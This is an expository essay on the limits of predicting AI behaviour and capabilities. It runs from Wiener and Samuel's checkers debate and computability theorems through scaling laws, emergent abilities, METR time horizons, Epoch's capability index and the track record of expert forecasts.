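Turing wrote that a teacher who knows little about what goes on inside the pupil may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. An experienced schoolteacher, for example, has a fair idea of what a class will be able to do by the summer without knowing any neuroscience, because earlier classes learned much the same things.

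### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can go beyond what its designers are capable of in some respects, which could make it both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in.

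Wiener conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long it would take. A machine works so much faster than its makers that they may understand what it did only after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted the business.

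As evidence he cited checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best known of them, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

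Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel was right that his program had no purposes of its own, and that its behaviour followed from its code and its games. But people can put something into a machine without knowing it. Someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has, in Samuel's sense, put in Pythagoras's theorem, and may never discover it. Wiener's argument requires only that people don't know what they have put in and that the machine is fast enough to act before they find out, so it applies even if the machine has no will.

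Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel also described how badly people had predicted what computers would be good at. Wiener had doubted that computers would take over the work of clerks and librarians, but information processing became their main use. The automatic factories he had expected were late because hardly anyone in the early 1950s had appreciated how much even a menial factory job depends on vision.

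### What the checkers program learned

Samuel had described his program in IBM's research journal in 1959. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as mobility. Samuel supplied the rules, the goal, the learning method and a list of 38 features. The program chose which 16 to use at any one time, how much weight to give each, and whether each counted for or against a position.

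It learned partly by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha did better, Beta copied Alpha's weights, so Alpha always had a reasonably good opponent.

Samuel fixed one term himself, the advantage in pieces. He noted that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have got better and better at giving its pieces away. The goal therefore came entirely from him, as he later told Wiener.

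Samuel's checkers program learned the weights of its features by playing. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them dropped out and came back with the opposite sign. After 13 or 14 games of a second series, many of the starting signs turned out to be wrong. Samuel called the speed of learning surprisingly high. After eight to ten hours of machine time, a program could play better than the person who had written it.

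He hadn't planned its strengths and weaknesses either. The program that learned weights played a good middle game but opened badly, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a particular corner. His other version, which memorised positions and their scores, soon imitated the masters in its openings and avoided most traps near the end, but it always played a poor middle game.

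Outsiders also misjudged the program. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes how the program beat a strong amateur, Robert Nealey, in 1962, and how the press reported this as a victory over a master. Nealey had made an elementary blunder. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. People still wrote for years afterward that computers had mastered checkers.

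One could at least tell from this program's design that it would only ever play checkers, a restriction Samuel had chosen. He contrasted his method, which needed reprogramming for every new application, with what he called the neural-net approach, in which rewards and punishments shape a randomly connected network. He thought that approach should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but it was far from practical. Today's language models are neural networks, and their designers can't set such a firm limit on what they will learn.

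### Actions, outcomes, abilities and limits

Arguments about whether AI is predictable often go wrong because people move between four different things that one might want to predict.

| What to predict | In chess | For a self-learning bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The next move | Which account it will charge an odd invoice to |
| Outcomes | Who wins | Whether the accounts will be right at the end of the year |
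| List of abilities | Which other games the program can play | Whether it will be able to draft contracts in two years |
| Upper limits | No player can escape a forced mate against correct play | It cannot recover a figure that nobody recorded |

You can know what a system is able to do without being able to predict what it will do. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article from Arbital (an online encyclopedia that had many articles on AI safety), gives the example of a beginner playing a strong chess program. The beginner can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over, because its only outputs are chess moves. The abilities of an AGI with a computer and an internet connection can't be listed so briefly.

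### The moves of a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into an argument about chess. If you could predict every move Deep Blue makes, you could play as well as it does by making the moves you predicted. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. The argument assumes that the game is too complicated to play perfectly and that the predictor has no help from a machine. Noughts and crosses fails the first condition, because anyone can learn the best moves, and then even a superintelligence couldn't surprise them.

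A reader's comment under the article challenges the second condition by suggesting that we could run Deep Blue's program by hand, with pencil and paper. In principle we could, but Wiener's point about time applies here too. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

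The argument also allows for good guesses. Kenneth Regan's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a statistical model that gives every legal move a probability, based on the player's strength and how a chess engine values the move compared with the alternatives. A strong player will probably choose a move that is far better than the rest, but the choice is much harder to predict when several moves are nearly equal.

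The outcome of an intelligent agent's actions can be predictable even when the individual actions are not. This is the central point of *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. He can't guess Garry Kasparov's next chess move, yet he confidently expects Kasparov to beat an ordinary grandmaster. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know, you can predict that you'll end up at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

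Chess ratings put a number on this. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With an advantage of 400 points this is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If we ignore draws and treat the games as independent, the weaker player has less than one chance in 10,000 of winning more games than the stronger one in a ten-game match. Now suppose you are extremely good at guessing the stronger player's moves and get each one right 90% of the time. You would predict all the moves of a 40-move game correctly about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰).

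Your prediction of who will win a chess game can also contain information that your predictions of the moves do not. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an invented player, RandomBlue. Before each move, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue could make in that position, and RandomBlue picks one at random using those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably strong for a reason you missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

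Some readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay found none of this remarkable. One pointed out that if a thermostat is set to 20 °C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on. The reader was right, and the same is true of any system that corrects its own errors. But to make such a prediction, you have to know the system's goal and already know that the system can reach it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the driver, who must want to reach the airport and must know the city.

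We lack that second piece of knowledge for a learner. A player's rating comes from games already played, and nobody can calculate it from a program's code. If you know that a machine is an excellent bookkeeper, you can predict that its accounts will be correct without predicting the individual entries. But this doesn't help you predict whether a machine that has never seen an invoice will become an excellent bookkeeper.

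### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019) formalizes Vinge's idea in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

The proof works only if the person predicts all the decisions, unaided. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen without being able to play like one. The proof also fails if the person can first run a copy of the machine on the same inputs. The person and the copy together then make the same decisions as the original, but this is no contradiction, because the copy is working out the decisions. Under these conditions, the result is true but follows almost directly from the definition it starts from. It also applies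 only to a machine that surpasses everyone, not to a learner still at the level of a clever fifteen-year-old.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance, and that we may be able to predict an overall result without predicting the steps that lead to it. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That may be true of actions, but the outcomes of chess games become less surprising as the gap in skill widens. The expected score is 0.5 between equal players, and the stronger player's expected score rises to 0.91 with a rating gap of 400 points and 0.99 with a gap of 800.

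His further conclusion, that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, does not follow. A programmer can give a chess program a filter that blocks every illegal move. You still can't predict its moves, but you can prove that they will be legal. Nobody yet knows how to define "safe" as precisely as "legal", which is a serious obstacle, but one separate from unpredictability.

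His review of the literature includes some good replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competing superintelligences would behave in some ways as economics predicts, and that if we knew the values of the first ones, we could predict much about the world they would create. This is the airport argument on a larger scale. It assumes a machine already powerful enough to achieve its goals, so we can't use it to predict which powers a new learner will acquire.

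### What computability theory rules out

A more mathematical argument starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and no checker can correctly tell which for every program and input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong about it.

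Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from halting to nearly everything else that programs do. Suppose a tester could examine any program's code and determine, without error, whether the program can do bookkeeping. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, discards the result, and then does bookkeeping perfectly. The new program can do bookkeeping if and only if P halts. The tester would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the tester cannot exist.

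The theorem rules out any single method that works for every possible program and never makes a mistake. It doesn't show that a particular program's abilities can't be read off its design, and engineers regularly prove useful facts about programs they have written with proof in mind. The theorem also allows a tester that sometimes answers "don't know."

The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't rule out answering questions with a fixed time limit. For example, someone can answer "Will this learner pass an accounting exam after a year of training on these data?" by training it for a year and giving it the exam. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientists Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who say that we can't verify what an algorithm will do unless we run it. This is too strong as a general claim, because we can sometimes prove what an algorithm will do without running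 it. Running a program also doesn't always settle whether it will halt, because a program that hasn't stopped yet may still stop later.

Computational irreducibility, an idea of the physicist Stephen Wolfram, comes closer to the practical difficulty. Some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to carry out a million steps. If training a large model is like this, predicting the result exactly takes at least as much computation as training the model. But for most systems that look irreducible, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Yampolskiy also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, the class of systems that includes the Game of Life. They found that some automata with no shortcut for predicting individual cells still follow simple, predictable rules at the level of large blocks. A model's abilities might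 likewise be predictable even if its individual parameters are not, but nobody has proved this yet.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, includes a result about learning itself. In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed that for one learning problem, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that a successful learner exists. This is a reason not to expect a complete theory of learning, but it has little bearing on real machines because the problem involves kinds of infinite sets that no actual computer handles.

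All these theorems deal with a program whose input is given. A learner at work gets its input from the world, where small causes can have large effects. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how errors grow when a ball bounces between round bumpers. If the gap between bumpers is five times their radius, an error in the ball's position grows at least tenfold with each bounce, so an error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes at least a centimetre after four bounces. Similarly small accidents may affect which client walks in on Monday, and therefore what the bookkeeping machine learns that week. Some things that matter are less sensitive to small errors, since, as another of Yudkowsky's readers remarked, everybody knows that the pinball will end up in the hole.

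### Tomorrow's knowledge

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, summarises his reasoning that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that scientific methods cannot predict this growth, and that they therefore cannot predict history. Mises Wire identifies the second premise as the key step. Popper thought it almost obvious. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as writing that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

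Popper was writing about human societies, but his argument seems to apply to any learner that makes discoveries. If someone could write down today the proof a machine will find next year, the proof would already exist, and the machine would no longer be discovering it.

This shows that we can't state the content of a discovery in advance, but not that we can't foresee the discovery. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to have the sequence of human DNA within about fifteen years, and they essentially had it in 2003. They couldn't have written out the sequence in 1990, but they knew what they were looking for and had a method that would find it. Similarly, someone who speaks no French can predict that a pupil will learn it.

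A forecaster can therefore hope to predict abilities that already have a name, such as bookkeeping, contract law or protein design. Popper's argument is stronger for abilities that nobody has thought of. In 1800 no one could have predicted radio engineering, because it depends on discoveries that nobody had made yet. No one knows how many of an AGI's eventual abilities would be of this kind.

Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results before it reaches them. His proof doesn't rule out one predictor forecasting another. A larger or faster machine might forecast what a smaller learner will become, but people would then face the same questions about the larger machine.

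### Limits that hold for every learner

Some predictions don't depend on a learner's design or its history. In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the physicist Michael Nielsen called it ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. He proposed starting with what the laws of physics rule out. No machine will send a message faster than light, for example. Arbital's example is that an agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, however clever it is.

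The available data also limits what a learner can learn, as it did for Turing's pupil, which had only rewards and punishments to learn from. If a client throws away the only record of a cash payment, and the payment left no other trace, no learner can recover the amount, however intelligent it is. Such limits need to be judged carefully, because a good learner may find traces that people overlook. For example, it might be able to work out the missing amount from the bank balance.

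Complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem requires, includes some proven limits. A program that sorts a thousand invoices by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, however it was designed or trained. But this limit applies only to programs that sort by comparing. A program that reads each invoice's date and puts the invoice in a slot for that date can sort them without comparing invoices with each other.

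Samuel calculated in his paper that exploring every possible line of play in checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. The arithmetic is right, and no computer will ever play perfect checkers that way. But in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations, because the team found ways to leave most of the game unexplored.

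## How well do trends and expert forecasts predict new capabilities?

Proven limits rule out very little of what a learner might do, so most forecasts of AI rely on a weaker basis, the assumption that a steady trend will continue. This works well for a language model's average error, which developers can forecast before they train the model. It has worked much less well for specific abilities such as competition mathematics, where experts have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated progress.

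### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers measure its error with the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, the one that came next in the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

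In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as developers add parameters, data or computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take about a hundred times the computation and lower the predicted loss to 1.81.

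Forecasts that extrapolate from smaller models can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation.

The formula predicts a model's average loss, but not what the model can do at a loss of 1.81 that it couldn't do at 1.94. An average over billions of tokens is smooth because it combines many separate skills, which may improve at different times. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to balance a ledger, and a model that learns this cuts its loss on those tokens by 3. Its average loss falls by only 0.00003, which is too little to notice. The formula also applies only if developers keep the same training method, so it doesn't cover what they add after the text-prediction stage.

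OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes both a successful forecast and a trend that didn't hold. The company forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Another task tested whether a model could judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered nearly every question correctly.

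### Fifty steps in a row

Steady improvement can also look like a jump. A bookkeeping job might have 50 steps, with a single mistake enough to ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, it gets the whole job right with probability r⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
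| 95% | 8% | 13 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Suppose a model must get all of a task's 50 steps right, and its errors are independent. If it is 90% reliable on each step, a tester would probably see no successes in a hundred attempts and might reasonably report that the model can't do the task. At 99%, it succeeds more often than it fails. Someone who measured only single steps would have seen a modest improvement in an already good model.

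Real agents don't behave quite like this because they can notice and fix mistakes, which makes jumps easier to produce. If a harness adds a check that corrects nine out of ten mistakes, reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the success rate on the whole job rises from 0.5% to 60%, without any change to the model's parameters.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply.

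Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A typical arithmetic test gives credit only if every digit is right, so it is like the 50-step job with fewer steps. When the team instead counted how many digits a model would have to change to correct its answer, the same GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under only two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

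Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, so the two sides disagreed less about the data than about what matters. An invoice total with four of its five digits correct is still wrong, so a customer who needs the right total experiences a jump when the model starts getting every digit right. Schaeffer's result was still good news for forecasters, because they can extrapolate from a measure that improves smoothly.

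Continuous scores don't remove every sudden jump in performance. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used a continuous score. Forecasters also have to know which smooth quantity to follow, and people often work that out only after the jump.

### Predicting scores since 2025

Researchers now often predict a model's test score in two stages. They use a scaling law to forecast how much probability the model will give to the correct answers, then a second curve to convert that probability into a score. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried this with small models that took about 1% of the computation of the large ones they wanted to predict. Their predictions came within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but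 were off by an average of about seven points on four others.

In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues at New York University got less encouraging results. They reanalysed published data on this kind of forecast and found that scores followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on different text, could make a predictable task unpredictable.

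These studies concern models that have only learned to predict text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In late 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta found that scores during such training follow an S-shaped curve, and they used the early part of the curve to predict the result of a run of 100,000 processor-hours. They predicted performance on more problems of the kind the model was practising, not whether it would learn other skills.

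*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) offers a looser rule. It states that developers can reliably automate a type of task, with no new science, if the training text covers its subject well and the answers can be checked automatically. The rule gives no dates or scores, but it is useful for sorting tasks. In bookkeeping, for example, a program can check that the columns balance but can't easily check whether a dinner was a business expense.

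### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares very different tasks by how long they take a skilled person in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. This length refers to the skilled person's time, and the model itself usually works for much less.

The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as

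P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Those figures make b about 0.8, so GPT-5 should have completed a bit over a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

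The 50-step example suggests why horizons might grow exponentially. In its last column, each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can finish with a 50% chance of success. This is consistent with METR's observation that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. However, the example assumes failures are random across tasks, but they depend on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

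In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, which gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year.

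This allows a rough test of the original trend. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and Astra came out some 18 months later. Doubling every seven months would have given Astra a horizon of about six hours, and doubling every four months about 23, both well short of a 40-hour working week. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, METR had noticed in 2025 that the pace might have picked up to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this. The essay expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November.

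The estimates for single models are less reliable than the trend. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for that model, and by spring 2026 it was running out of them. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR soon added a warning to its page that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

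Two outsiders have reanalyzed METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and for people who tried a task and failed. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would shift the date of a forecast by only about five months.

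*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI systems than tasks that take 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress may have sped up or slowed down even where METR's chart shows a straight line.

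It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a very long task. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, points out in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that several people can't share the work of debugging one failing test, but a year-long software project nearly always divides into shorter pieces. If AI agents could reliably do two-week tasks and split up projects themselves, they might make progress on projects of any length, and the horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into clean pieces may itself take someone two months.

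### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and are checked automatically. METR compares them to work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the company, and says agents do worse on messier tasks.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above" the bar on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

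The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap makes the famous chart misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the most advanced models of September, Naam puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes of real work.

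Some of the difference may arise because some of the companies' tasks were impossible, which would lower the 80% figure however good the model is. Naam answers this objection, among others. Even at face value, a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on benchmarks. Naam's more important claim is that it improves more slowly. He says OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short time, but if the pattern continues, the trend in METR's original tasks will be a poor guide to how well models can do jobs.

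### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The difficulty in doing so is that models have taken different tests, and the tests aren't equally hard. Epoch, a research group, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The units are arbitrary. When Epoch launched the index in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

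An invented example shows why this helps. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a sharpness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 136 scores 20%. If capability rises by 14 points a year, the scores over the next three years are 50%, 80% and 94%. Judged by these scores alone, progress would seem to have slowed in the last year, even though capability rose by 14 points every year.

The actual rate since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year, according to an analysis Epoch published in September 2026. At that rate, scores would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that month, according to Epoch's newsletter, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

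Part of the reason may be that AI systems now do some of the research, and a trend fitted to research done by people need not hold once machines do much of it. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the share of this speed-up due to AI "very unexpected". Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

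Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such charts. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a step from 130 to 140 on an AI index is as big an improvement as one from 160 to 170. Without a scale whose steps are equal, he argues, you can't say whether AI is improving exponentially or levelling off. This objection seems right about the shape of a curve, but it weakens modest forecasts less, such as the forecast that next year's models will pass tests that this year's fail.

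### What one number leaves out

A model's ability can vary by field in ways that a single score doesn't show. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that Astra scored 166 overall at release, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower than Astra overall but three points higher in software engineering.

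The index also covers only abilities that have a benchmark. Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

For a self-learning machine, the biggest omission is what it learns after release. Most benchmarks give a model each problem afresh, so they test the parameters θ with an empty store s and measure almost nothing about the rule U that will fill it. Two bookkeeping systems could both score 170 on the day a firm installs them, even if one goes on to keep good notes on every client and the other repeats its mistakes.

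### From chess champions to folded laundry

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true thirty years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", and two years later Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

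Early AI researchers had seen programs prove theorems in logic and play passable checkers, and they assumed that programs would soon do things people find easier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) describes a related mistake that Mitchell also warned about. When a machine does one task well, we guess its other abilities from that performance, as we would a person's.

Brooks warned against excitement about AI, but his essay also shows how people can underestimate its progress. As evidence that AGI was far off, he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. Four years later, OpenAI's first Codex model was writing short programs from English descriptions.

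Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 review. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made, which suggests that people were choosing a comfortable distance rather than calculating one. The review also found that experts predicted no differently from amateurs, and newspapers and other researchers often repeated this. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

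Forecasts of particular tasks are more useful than dates for AGI, because many of them have now come due. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks a year later. Some of the results:

| Task | Forecast | What happened | Progress |
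|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 | Not by 2022 | Slower than expected |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | 2025 | Much faster |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 12.7% by June 2022 | 50.3% | Much faster |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% by June 2022 | 67.5% | Faster |
| Recognise images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% by June 2022 | 66.6% | Slower |

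The researchers in the survey also expected AI to take more than forty years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten years after the survey.

Survey answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a larger survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median date for occupations was 69 years later, although machines that could do every task should presumably be able to do every job.

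### Forecasters against each other

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in AI and other fields and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting politics and economics. By 2025, the institute could score four of the AI questions, three about benchmarks and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the AI specialists had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI specialists had put it at 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

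Knowing the subject helped, but the specialists were still badly surprised. The superforecasters' general habits, such as assuming slow change, work well in politics but probably make their AI forecasts less accurate.

Raising forecasts in response to these surprises would have been a mistake in 2025, when some predictions were already too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought it plausible that models would reach a horizon of eight hours by that August, as companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April by several well-known forecasters, predicted that models would solve 85% of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, by the end of August. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best score was about 75%.

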